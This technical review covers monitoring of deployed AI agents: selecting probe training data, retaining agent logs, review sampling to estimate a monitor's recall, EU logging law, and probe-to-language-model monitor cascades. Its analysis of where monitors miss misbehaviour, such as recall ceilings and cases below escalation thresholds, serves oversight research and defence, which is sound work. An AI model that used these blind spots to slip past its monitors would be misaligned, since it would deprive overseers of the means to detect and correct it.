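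The closest tests on language models concern training data rather than monitors. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) examines how to choose which pairs of answers people should compare when training a reward model, which learns to score answers by human preference. It applies D-optimality to the activations just before the model's final layer, using plug-in estimates of $p_i$. Among eight selection methods tested on two data sets and three language models, two from classical experimental design performed best and were the most stable.

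*FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) used activations from the same place to choose sentences for fine-tuning. It avoided the circularity by replacing the true information with a lower bound that doesn't depend on the unknown weights, then greedily maximising the bound's log-determinant. The selected sentences led to lower prediction errors than those chosen by the other methods tested. The bound assumes that the model's predictions stay uncertain enough, so it provides little information about cases where the answer is nearly certain.

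Activations aren't always a good guide to which examples are useful. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, used them to choose examples for a prompt. They found rank correlations of at most 0.33 across all tasks and models, and advise against the method. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026), which selects examples for fine-tuning, warns that covering the space of activations doesn't necessarily find the examples that train a model well. Neither result concerns probes, whose weights apply directly to the activations.

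No published monitoring probe appears to have been trained on examples chosen by optimal design. However, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how much examples of one kind teach a probe about other kinds, which such a design would have to take into account. The study trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that followed the user's instruction.

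The three tasks needed similar amounts of data within a single kind of conversation, with a probe typically achieving half of its eventual improvement after 7 to 11 examples of that kind. They differed in how well that training carried over to other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. The kinds of high-stakes conversation are therefore nearly interchangeable as measurements, and it matters little how a developer divides the labels among them, but for instruction-following every kind needs its own share. Checkervarty's test requires only a generated data set with each example's kind recorded, so a developer can run it before paying for labels.

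### Precise weights and rare misbehaviour

A probe on a layer with 4,096 activations has at least 4,096 weights, but developers often have only a few hundred labels. Without prior knowledge, the determinant of $M$ is then zero whichever cases the developer chooses. Shen and colleagues describe a version that adds a multiple of the identity matrix, and Deb and colleagues start from the identity matrix. With so few labels, the result depends heavily on that addition, and the method mostly picks cases with large activations that differ from one another. Some of these cases may be garbled text or other unusual inputs that a linear probe fits poorly.

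The D-criterion also gives equal importance to precision in every direction, although many directions may not affect which cases cross the alarm threshold. A developer could instead minimise the average variance of the scores on cases near the threshold, an approach closer to the c-criterion. Even perfectly estimated weights wouldn't separate harmful from harmless cases if the layer's activations for the two overlap.

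If misbehaviour is rare, the design may also have few examples to choose from. With only 20 harmful cases, it makes sense to label and use all of them, which leaves only the harmless cases to choose. A few harmful cases may still be enough. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that its probes worked with very few positive examples when they had plenty of negative ones. However, its test with text from outside the model was spam detection, which is easy for modern language models, and the paper cautions that the result may not extend to new and complex misbehaviour. Using a language model to write more positive examples may not solve the shortage, since some of the generated spam messages were nearly identical.

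The developer can train the probe on cases chosen for their information but should set its threshold on a separate random sample of harmless traffic. A design that favours uncertain cases will select many harmless ones with unusually high scores, so a threshold that allows 1% false alarms among the selected harmless cases could be much too strict for ordinary traffic.

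## Deciding which logs to keep and which records to review

An operator can use a random sample of ordinary traffic to set a threshold only if that traffic is still stored. Storage decisions therefore limit what reviewers can do later, and operators usually can't recover deleted tool results or network logs.

### What agents leave on disk

Developers usually build agents with a software framework, which also determines what is saved. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured eight frameworks over 1,061 runs, each in a fresh, isolated environment. In the main test, an agent had to find the answers to five questions in ten documents totalling 600 KB. All eight frameworks used the same model, tools and tasks.

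Five frameworks answered every question correctly and saved between 0.32 MB and 5.10 MB of records per task. A sixth, SmolAgents, also answered every question correctly but saved nothing. An operator who checks only whether the agent works won't notice that it leaves no records for investigators.

Yu and colleagues also graded each record from 0 to 3 by whether it could reproduce the conversation that the model had received at each step. CrewAI kept 0.32 MB and scored 1. The OpenAI Agents SDK kept 0.33 MB and scored 3, as did LangGraph, which kept 5.10 MB. To check the top grade, they recorded 194 requests to the model, and all of them matched the conversations rebuilt from the saved files.

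Much of the difference in storage between frameworks comes from how they save data rather than what the agents do. When Yu and colleagues replayed the same run through the seven frameworks that save anything, the largest save was 6.7 times the size of the smallest. Some frameworks save the whole history again after every step, so doubling the length of a task can nearly quadruple the storage. In one test, LangGraph stored 323 MB after an agent checked a 2 KB status file 200 times.

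Yu and colleagues tested a remedy called content addressing. A program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each long piece of text, stores the text once, and replaces every copy with the hash. This made the saved records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller. All 310 files passed the restoration checks, and every framework kept its original grade for reconstructing the conversation.

Ordinary tools can miss this saving. A search for repeated blocks in LangGraph's raw database file found almost no duplication, although the file held about twelve copies of the same content. The database had split the copies across pages at different points, so the blocks didn't line up.

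### What must be kept

Yu and colleagues divide saved data into decisions, observations, derivations and duplicates. The division is conceptual, and they did not sort every byte into these categories, but it is a workable rule for deciding what to keep. The table applies it to the agent that repairs the nightly backup.

| Kind of data | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The model's messages, reasoning and tool calls | Keep, because another run may produce different ones |
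| Observations | The error log as the agent read it | Keep, unless an identical copy exists elsewhere |
| Derivations | Checkpoints, activations | Delete if the operator can rebuild them |
| Duplicates | The same error log in forty checkpoints | Keep one copy and refer to it |

The operator should treat a summary as a decision if a language model wrote it and the agent then acted on it, although Yu and colleagues list summaries among the derivations. Activations count as derivations only if the operator can recompute them, which requires the weights and the complete text, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Of the six frameworks with the top grade, only two saved the system prompt. Three kept it in the program's code, where the operator would have to save each version separately, and LangGraph's test set-up had no system prompt.

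Numerical logs can shrink further if some loss of precision is acceptable. *Lossy Compression of Network Feature Data* (Palmese, Merlach and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a day of traffic from a university campus, with over 14 million connections and more than 175 numbers describing each. Storing those numbers with fewer bits made the compressed logs another four to six times smaller, and a classifier could still identify the internet domain each connection went to almost as well as before. However, the researchers chose that question in advance, and an investigator may later ask a different one, so it seems prudent to round only the older logs, or those that have raised no alarm.

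### Three retention rules

Even compact logs accumulate, so the operator eventually has to delete whole traces. One option is to keep everything for a short period, such as 30 days. Investigators can then go back to any recent trace, but they will have no record of an incident discovered 60 days after it happened. The operator can instead keep only the traces that raised an alarm, which stores the most misbehaviour per gigabyte. A third option is to keep a random share of all traces, which represents the traffic fairly but contains very little misbehaviour.

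The second rule has a serious defect when an operator uses it alone. Suppose a monitor flags 50,000 of a million traces, and reviewers find misbehaviour in 5,000 of them. If $M$ is the number of cases the monitor missed, its recall is

$$\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}000+M}.$$

The operator has deleted the other 950,000 traces, so $M$ could be anything from 0 to 950,000, and recall anything from 100% to 0.5%. Reviewing more of the flagged traces won't narrow this range. User complaints might reveal some missed cases, but the operator wouldn't know what share of the total they represent. The operator also couldn't test a new monitor on the cases the old one missed, where a new signal would be most useful.

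Combining the three rules avoids this with a modest amount of storage. Suppose the operator keeps everything for 30 days, and after that keeps only the flagged 5% and a random 1% of the rest. A year of history then takes up about as much space as 50 days of complete logs.

The operator should sample whole traces, because a message from the middle of a task is hard to judge without what came before it. For the random share, it also makes sense to record more signals than the current monitor reads, so that the operator can later check what an extra signal would have added. Some signals, such as detailed network activity, can't be recovered afterwards, so the operator has to choose which tasks to record them for before those tasks begin.

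### Weighting the records that remain

A store that holds all flagged traces and 1% of the others gives a distorted picture of the traffic. Inverse-probability weighting corrects it. If the operator keeps and reviews record $i$ with a known probability $\pi_i$, the estimated number of misbehaviour cases is

$$\widehat{T} = \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. Record $i$ adds $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing the rest of the time, so on average it adds exactly $y_i$. An unflagged record kept with a probability of 1% counts as 100 records. If reviewers then read only 40% of the kept records, the probabilities multiply to 0.4%, and each reviewed record counts as 250.

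Alarm-only retention sets $\pi_i$ to zero for every unflagged record, and no weight can make up for that.

The weighted estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose 95 of the 950,000 unflagged traces contain misbehaviour, and reviewers read the whole 1% sample. They will usually find zero, one or two cases, and each counts as 100, so the estimate will usually be 0, 100 or 200. Its standard deviation is 97, slightly more than the true count of 95.

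An operator can reduce the noise by keeping suspicious records with a higher probability, even those below the alarm threshold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies this method to posts that break a platform's rules, using a machine-learning score to make risky posts more likely to be sampled. In production, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times higher than when sampling depended only on how often people saw a post. If the score becomes less accurate over time, the estimates get noisier but not biased, because the weights are calculated from the actual sampling probabilities. Favoring high scores too strongly makes the estimates worse, because a violation with a very low score then gets a very large weight.

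### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Suppose reviewers can read $n$ records in total. Split the traffic into groups, and let group $h$ make up a share $W_h$ of it and have a misbehaviour rate $p_h$. If reviewers read $n_h$ random records from each group, the estimate of the overall rate is $\sum_h W_h\hat p_h$, and its variance is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

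One more review in group $h$ lowers the variance by roughly $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a review to the first group improves the estimate. At the best split the reductions are all equal, which means that

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_j W_jS_j}.$$

This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Large groups get more reviews, and so do groups whose records vary more.

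In the running example, flagged traffic is 5% of the total and 10% of it is misbehaviour, while the other 95% has a rate of 0.01%. The products are

$$0.05\times\sqrt{0.1\times0.9} = 0.0150, \qquad 0.95\times\sqrt{0.0001\times0.9999} \approx 0.0095.$$

Of 10,000 reviews, about 6,120 should therefore go to flagged traffic and 3,880 to the rest. The standard error of the estimated misbehaviour rate is then $(0.0150+0.0095)/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or about 0.00025. With a true rate of about 0.0051, a simple random sample of 10,000 records would have a standard error of 0.00071, so Neyman allocation cuts the variance by a factor of about 8.4.

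| Split of 10,000 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error | Cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 500 | about 9,500 | 0.000712 | 51 |
| Half and half | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.000251 | 500 |
| Neyman allocation | 6,120 | 3,880 | 0.000245 | 612 |
| Flagged traffic only | 10,000 | 0 | cannot be estimated | 1,000 |

The formula depends on the misbehaviour rates that the reviews are supposed to estimate, but a rough guess is enough here because an even split has nearly the same standard error as the best split.

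A language model can review every record first, and people can then check a sample to correct its judgements. Human reviews are most useful where the model predicts people's ratings poorly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that sampling two groups at separate rates, rather than a single rate, reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9% when the model explained 80% of the variance in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other. This gain is small compared with the gain from separating flagged from unflagged traffic, where the misbehaviour rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

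### When reviewers find no missed cases

The standard error of 0.00025 is correct, but an operator shouldn't use it to build the usual normal confidence interval. Reviewers can expect to find only about 0.4 cases of misbehaviour among the 3,880 unflagged records, and there is a 68% chance they find none. If they find none, the estimated misbehaviour rate and variance for unflagged traffic are both zero, so estimated recall is 100% and the interval leaves out the uncertainty about missed misbehaviour.

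An exact binomial limit handles this better. If a review of $m$ records finds no missed cases, setting $(1-p)^m$ to 5% gives an upper limit on the true rate $p$ of about $3/m$, which is 0.077% for $m = 3{,}880$. If the rate in flagged traffic is 10%, recall could still be as low as 87%, compared with the true figure of 98% in the example.

Cankaya and colleagues use the same calculation for audits of a data centre's traffic. The data centre keeps its records, and an auditor keeps only their hashes. The auditor later asks to see a random selection of the records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give the auditor a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

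If an operator mainly wants to know the monitor's recall, Neyman allocation for the overall rate puts too many reviews into flagged traffic, because most of the uncertainty about recall comes from missed cases. Neyman allocation for recall, using a linear approximation, assigns only about 290 reviews to flagged traffic and 9,710 to the rest. If reviewers found no missed cases in those 9,710 records, the lower limit on recall would rise from 87% to about 94%. But reviewers would catch only about 30 cases of misbehaviour instead of 612.

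Pooling results over time is less drastic. After a year of monthly reviews under Neyman allocation, reviewers would have read about 46,500 unflagged records and could expect to have found four or five missed cases among them. Pooling works only if the rate stays fairly stable, and the calculations also assume that the operator fixes the split before looking at the results.

### Reviews that catch misbehaviour

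The table above shows that reviews used for measurement find fewer cases. Neyman allocation assigns 3,880 reviews to unflagged traffic, and the same number of reviews of flagged traffic would have found about 388 more cases. An operator who needs to stop harm today may reasonably give fewer reviews to the random sample, but giving it none would bring back the problem of alarm-only retention.

When misuse is rare, most flagged traffic is harmless. Pramod and colleagues argue that operators therefore set the alarm threshold based on how much reviewers can read rather than on a target share of true alarms. They cite earlier experiments in which people could review only 2% of an agent's traces.

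Among flagged records, the one with the highest score isn't always the best to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) ranks a language model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, and how much the review costs. On a benchmark where people could review 20% of the answers, this ranking nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on the main measure of avoided errors. It did better on a measure of the risk remaining after review, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix. For an AI monitor, the same idea would mean reviewing an agent that is still running before one with the same score that finished yesterday.

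### Legal limits on keeping and deleting logs

Yu and colleagues are less concerned about the cost of disks than about the obligations that come with stored data. In the European Union, some of those obligations set a minimum period for keeping logs, and others limit how long an operator may keep them.

The AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems. Such systems include AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment and biometric identification (Annex III), and AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). An agent that repairs backups would probably be in neither group. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, or monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum log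 contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention activations or written reasoning, so most operators will have to decide for themselves which signals to log.

Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces a matching duty for providers, who develop the system or sell it under their own name. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period in both cases. A 30-day window would be too short for these logs, and a six-month window would increase storage under the combined retention rule from the equivalent of about 50 days of complete logs to about 190.

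None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also allows the EU's AI Office to order an operator to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power applies to systems the Office supervises directly, including those built into very large online platforms. An operator therefore needs a way to suspend automatic deletion.

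*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, allows organisations to keep personal data, including any in logs, in a form that identifies people only for as long as their purpose requires. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held*, the GDPR sets no fixed periods for different types of data, but organisations must delete or securely dispose of the data once the purpose has ended. Agent traces often contain names, emails and passwords, so the chance that they might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep them all.

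A random sample may be easier to justify than a complete archive because it is smaller and has a defined use. The GDPR allows longer storage for purely statistical purposes if the organisation has suitable safeguards, but a lawyer would need to judge whether measuring a monitor's recall qualifies. An operator can also delete each trace's text after review and keep only the verdict, the monitors' scores and the sampling probability. These are enough to estimate recall for monitors that have already scored the trace, but testing a new monitor requires the text.

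Deletion can also distort the estimates. If people ask the operator to erase their data, the remaining unflagged records no longer represent everyone, and raising their weights slightly helps only if the erased records were similar to the others. Content addressing makes deletion harder, because several traces may share one stored copy of a text. Yu and colleagues warn that removing a reference to the text doesn't delete it, so the operator has to track and erase texts that no trace refers to any longer. They also recommend a separate store for each customer, since matching hashes can reveal that two customers hold the same document.

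## Looking further only when a first check is unclear

Monitoring a fixed set of signals uses as much of the budget on an obviously harmless request as on a doubtful one. Most requests are harmless, and many are easy to recognise as such. An operator can therefore save a great deal of the budget by running a lightweight monitor on every request and a more resource-intensive one only when the first result is unclear.

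### Three outcomes from one score

Kramár and colleagues set out the rule for a probe followed by a language model. The operator chooses a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and an upper threshold $\tau_2$, and the probe gives each case a score $s$:

1. If $s \le \tau_1$, the case passes.
2. If $s \ge \tau_2$, the system raises an alarm.
3. If $s$ lies between the thresholds, the language model decides.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9, and the agent is repairing the nightly backup. Printing a log might score 0.03 on the probe, so the case passes. Emailing the company's passwords to a stranger might score 0.97, which raises an alarm. Copying the whole database to an outside server might score 0.5, because a backup and a theft can look alike. That score falls between the thresholds, so the language model reads the trace to check whether the user asked for a copy on that server.

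Some systems have no upper threshold and send every case scoring above $\tau_1$ to the second monitor. Few cases score very high, so this adds little work for the second monitor, and it keeps the first monitor from raising false alarms without a second check.

### The cost of a cascade

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the first monitor, $c_2$ the cost of the second, and $q$ the share of cases that the first monitor escalates. Every case costs $c_1$, and a share $q$ of them costs a further $c_2$, so the average cost per case is

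$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first was about a third of the size of the second, used about a third of the compute, and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per case, the cascade uses an average of $0.333 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.433$ units per case. The first classifier accounts for $0.333/0.433$, or 77%, of that compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

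Running the second classifier on everything would cost 1 unit, so the cascade cuts the cost by a factor of 2.3. A cascade saves money as long as $q$ is below $1 - c_1/c_2$, which is two thirds here. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would lower the cascade's cost by only 12%, while a free first stage would lower it by 77%.

A probe uses almost no compute, and Cunningham and colleagues later made one the first stage. It escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives about 0.055 units of compute per case. That is 7.9 times less than before, close to the reduction of roughly 8 times that they report. However, nearly all the compute now depends on the escalation rate, $q$. If a change in traffic doubled $q$, the new cascade would use twice as much compute, while the old one would use 23% more. An operator with a probe as the first stage therefore needs spare capacity for days when the probe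 escalates more traffic than usual.

### The recall ceiling

If only escalated cases can raise an alarm, the second monitor can't recover anything that the first one let pass:

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid Y=1) = \Pr(\text{escalated}\mid Y=1)\,\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid \text{escalated}, Y=1) \le \Pr(\text{escalated}\mid Y=1).$$

Suppose the first monitor escalates 90% of misbehaviour and the second catches 95% of the misbehaviour it receives. The cascade's recall is then 85.5%, and even a perfect second monitor would raise it only to 90%. An upper threshold doesn't change this limit, because misbehaviour that scores below $\tau_1$ still passes.

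The ceiling is the first monitor's recall at the escalation threshold, and this threshold can be much lower than one for raising alarms. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all escalated cases are harmless, so $q$ is close to the first monitor's false-positive rate. An operator who can escalate 5% of traffic should therefore compare first-stage monitors by their recall at a 5% false-positive rate. The monitor with the highest recall at 0.1% may not be the best choice.

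### Four cascades

Cascades differ in what they do with the first score once the second monitor has run. In the final system from Cunningham and colleagues, the two scores (before conversion to probabilities) are combined:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Keeping the probe's score makes sense because the probe and the text classifier miss somewhat different attacks, so the cascade can do better than the classifier alone. If the escalation threshold is loose, the probe escalates some attacks that the classifier would miss by itself, and the combined score can still catch them.

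Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored requests without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those it escalated. The earlier cascade's refusal rate was slightly lower, at 0.036%. Human testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. The earlier cascade had a higher rate, five in 569,000, but even at that rate, the same number of attempts would turn up one failure or none almost half the time.

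Compute fell about 40-fold compared with the older single classifier that read every exchange. Only part of this came from the cascade. Escalating 5.5% of cases costs about 18 times less than running the same second stage on all of them, which leaves a factor of a little over 2 for the newer classifier and more efficient software. (Cunningham and colleagues put the saving from the updated second stage alone at 3 times, so the reported figures don't multiply exactly.)

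Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In this cascade, when the probe's result was unclear, they discarded its score and used Flash's answer instead. On their weighted measure of error, Flash alone scored 2.04% and the probe alone 2.64%. The best cascade had a lower error than either, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance.

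They report two results that are easy to confuse. One is that the setting with the lowest error defers 8% of cases to Flash, according to the main text, or about 3%, according to an appendix. The other is that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. If every case cost the same, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the 8% and the one fiftieth can't describe the same setting unless the deferred prompts were much shorter than average.

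Deferring more cases to Flash than in the lowest-error setting made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Cascades with Flash also did better than cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the cost estimate left out Pro's reasoning.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted all cases by the probe's score, sent the $k$% nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. They used the median because the probe's scores were not reliable probabilities, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest doubt. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reading only 40% of cases, the cascade did as well as that model alone on all of them. In general, the cascades matched a language model with a half to a third of its compute. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model that was weaker than the probe still improved the results, but no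 cascade beat the best language model, Llama-3.3-70B, run on every case.

McKenzie and colleagues escalate the cases around the median probe score, which suits their test data because half of it was high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, perhaps one case in 1,000 is misbehaviour. A good probe would rank most of that misbehaviour near the top, so the 40% of cases around the median would contain almost none of it. An operator would need to escalate cases near the alarm threshold instead. McKenzie and colleagues also measured the cascades by AUROC rather than by recall at a low false-positive rate.

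A cascade can also run entirely within one probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe on a prompt's average activations $z$ and add terms that capture combinations of activations:

$$s_n(z) = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{kr}\,(u_{kr}^\top z)^k.$$

The second-degree term responds to pairs of activations, the third-degree term to groups of three, and so on up to the fifth degree. After each term, the program converts the score to a probability. It stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1, and otherwise adds the next term. Oldfield and colleagues train the terms in order and freeze the earlier ones, so the probe still works if the program stops early.

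They tested the method on harmful prompts with four language models. Using all five degrees raised the F1 score by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points over a linear probe. F1 balances recall against the share of alarms that are correct. The cascade often did about as well as the full formula and used, on average, only slightly more weights than the linear probe. Adding more terms sometimes made the results worse.

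Stopping early saves little computation in absolute terms. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the full formula takes about 2 million operations per prompt, and a small language model needs thousands of times more for a single token. All of the formula's terms use the same averaged activations, so a difficult case gets more computation but no new evidence. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a language model could serve as a final stage.

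### Choosing the thresholds

If an operator can put a price on mistakes, the prices determine the thresholds. Let $p$ be the probability of misbehaviour after the first check, $M$ the cost of a miss and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Passing the case has an expected cost of $pM$, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. If the second monitor never makes mistakes, escalating costs $c_2$. Escalation is therefore the cheapest choice when

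$$\frac{c_2}{M} < p < 1-\frac{c_2}{F}.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$, $F = 10$ and $c_2 = 1$, the operator should escalate cases whose probability is between 0.1% and 90%. The range is narrower if the second monitor makes mistakes, because using it is then worth less.

This calculation needs reliable probabilities, which probes often don't provide. Kramár and colleagues instead work from labelled cases. The simplest version puts the two thresholds at equal distances from the probe's usual alarm threshold. Their better method chooses the thresholds separately:

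1. Sort the cases by probe score, and start with the language model deciding all of them.
2. Calculate how much the total error would change if the probe passed the lowest-scoring cases, for every possible number of cases.
3. Do the same for raising alarms on the highest-scoring cases.
4. Hand cases to the probe from whichever end adds the least error per language-model call saved, and repeat until the cost fits the budget.

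The two ends can be treated separately because passing a low-scoring case doesn't affect the result for a high-scoring one. In step 4, the program moves cases in blocks because one bad case may come before many good ones. The added error can be negative at first, when the probe is right and the language model is wrong.

The weights given to different errors matter as much as the search. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, down from fifty times in an earlier version. Their selected probe, used alone, missed 39% of attacks spread over several turns with the earlier weights and 26% with the later ones.

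When the budget is fixed, an operator may do better by switching at random between two settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one setting escalates 2% of cases and has an error of 4%, another escalates 6% and has an error of 2%, and no setting between them improves on the first. An operator who can escalate 3% can't afford the second setting, and the first leaves a third of the budget unused. Using the second setting on a random quarter of cases gives

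$$0.75\times2\% + 0.25\times6\% = 3\% \text{ escalated}, \qquad 0.75\times4\% + 0.25\times2\% = 3.5\% \text{ error}.$$

The mixture has a lower error than any single setting within the operator's budget. If the budget allowed escalating 6%, the operator would have no reason to randomise, because an average of two errors can't be lower than the smaller one. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a single setting for their lowest-error cascade. They add that fixed thresholds are easier to debug and that randomising may be undesirable for security.

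All these methods set thresholds after training the monitors. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) instead train the classifiers and the escalation rule together, using a loss that adds a penalty for the stages used to a penalty for errors. The second classifier can then specialise in the cases it will receive. They prove that minimising this loss leads to the best cascade in the limit, provided that each stage's evidence includes everything relevant from the earlier stages. The probe and text classifier from Cunningham and colleagues probably don't meet that condition, since each seems to contain evidence that the other misses. Liu and colleagues studied classification in general and did not test their method on AI monitors.

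### Choosing the next signal from many

With a longer list of signals, the operator needs a rule that chooses the next signal after any combination of results. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend greedy selection to this problem. Let $\psi$ be the results so far and $S_\psi$ the signals that produced them. The expected gain from signal $s$ is

$$\Delta(s\mid\psi) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[f(S_\psi\cup\{s\},\phi)-f(S_\psi,\phi)\ \big|\ \psi\big],$$

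where the average is over the cases that are consistent with $\psi$. The function $f$ is adaptive monotone if this gain is never negative. It is adaptive submodular if the gain never rises as results come in:

$$\Delta(s\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(s\mid\psi') \quad\text{whenever } \psi' \text{ contains all the results in } \psi.$$

This condition has to hold for every possible set of results, so it depends on the probabilities of those results as well as on $f$. Adaptive greedy selection adds one step to the fixed version. After choosing the signal with the largest $\Delta(s\mid\psi)$, or the largest per unit of cost, the operator observes it and adds the result to $\psi$ before calculating the next gains.

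If all signals cost the same and $f$ is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, the greedy policy averages at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the value of the best adaptive policy that observes the same number of signals. The guarantee weakens gradually if the operator's probabilities are wrong. For example, if each chosen signal has at least half of the largest available gain, the policy still averages at least $1-e^{-1/2}$, or 39%, of that value. Lazy evaluation also works here, and it made the calculation roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems.

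Golovin and Krause extend their results to checks with unequal costs by using gain per unit of cost. But when each case has a strict budget limit, using a cheap rule first can leave too little for a much better reader, as in a fixed design.

### An example with two probes and two readers

Suppose that an operator wants a clear answer to three questions about each case. Whether the request is harmful has a weight of 5, whether the agent is stealing data has a weight of 3, and whether it is deceiving the user has a weight of 2. The value of a set of signals is the total weight of the questions it settles. The budget is 6 units per case, and the numbers are invented:

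- Probe A costs 1 unit and settles the harmful-request question in 70% of cases.
- Probe B costs 1 unit and settles the deception question in 60% of cases.
- Reader C costs 4 units, reads the actions and always settles the data-theft question.
- Reader D costs 4 units, reads the reasoning and always settles the other two questions.

The table shows the expected gain per unit of cost after each possible result.

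| Results so far | A | B | C | D | Next signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | A |
| A clear | – | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | B |
| A clear, B clear | – | – | 0.75 | 0 | C |
| A clear, B unclear | – | – | 0.75 | 0.5 | C |
| A unclear | – | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | D |

If probe A gives a clear answer, the operator runs the other probe and uses the rest of the budget to read the actions, which settles an average weight of 9.2. If probe A's answer is unclear, the operator skips the other probe and reads the reasoning, which settles a weight of 7. The overall average is $0.7\times9.2+0.3\times7 = 8.54$, the highest any policy within the budget can achieve. The best fixed set, A, B and C, averages 7.7.

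Golovin and Krause prove that a value function like this one is adaptive submodular if the signals' results are independent of one another. Independence is doubtful for two probes on the same model. Some cases may be easy for both, so a clear answer from A would raise the chance of a clear answer from B above 60%. B's expected gain would then rise after A's result, which adaptive submodularity does not allow. In Golovin and Krause's extreme example, all signals work or none do, with equal probability, so each signal has an expected gain of one half at the start and 1 after another signal has worked.

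### Which monitoring objectives qualify

Investigators who want to explain an alarm might list the possible causes, such as a malicious user, an instruction hidden in a tool result or a software fault, and give each a probability. If they know what every log would show under each cause, they can value a set of logs by the total probability of the causes it rules out. Golovin and Krause prove that this value is adaptive submodular. Investigators need to modify the objective when results are noisy.

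Catching misbehaviour generally doesn't satisfy adaptive submodularity, which rules out an earlier result increasing the expected gain from a later check. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is misbehaviour and a reader catches 90% of it. If the reader is the first check, it catches an average of 0.0009 instances of misbehaviour per case it reads. If a suspicious probe score first raises the probability of misbehaviour to 5%, the reader's expected gain rises to 0.045, which is 50 times as much. Cascades are useful because of increases like this.

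Mutual information has the same problem, even when the signals are independent given the target and fixed sets of signals have diminishing returns. If the probability of misbehaviour is one in 1,000, the uncertainty about it is 0.011 bits, so no signal can provide more than that. If a suspicious result raises the probability to 5%, the uncertainty rises to 0.286 bits, and the next signal can be far more informative. The next signal's average value over all possible results still diminishes.

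Adaptive greedy selection can fail badly here. A probe that can escalate cases but not raise alarms catches nothing directly, so its expected gain is zero and the greedy rule would never choose it. Golovin and Krause also prove, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, that without adaptive submodularity no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reasonable share of the best value in general.

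The theory also assumes that observing a signal doesn't change the case. Reading a log meets this assumption, but asking an agent a question mid-task may not, because the agent could act differently afterwards.

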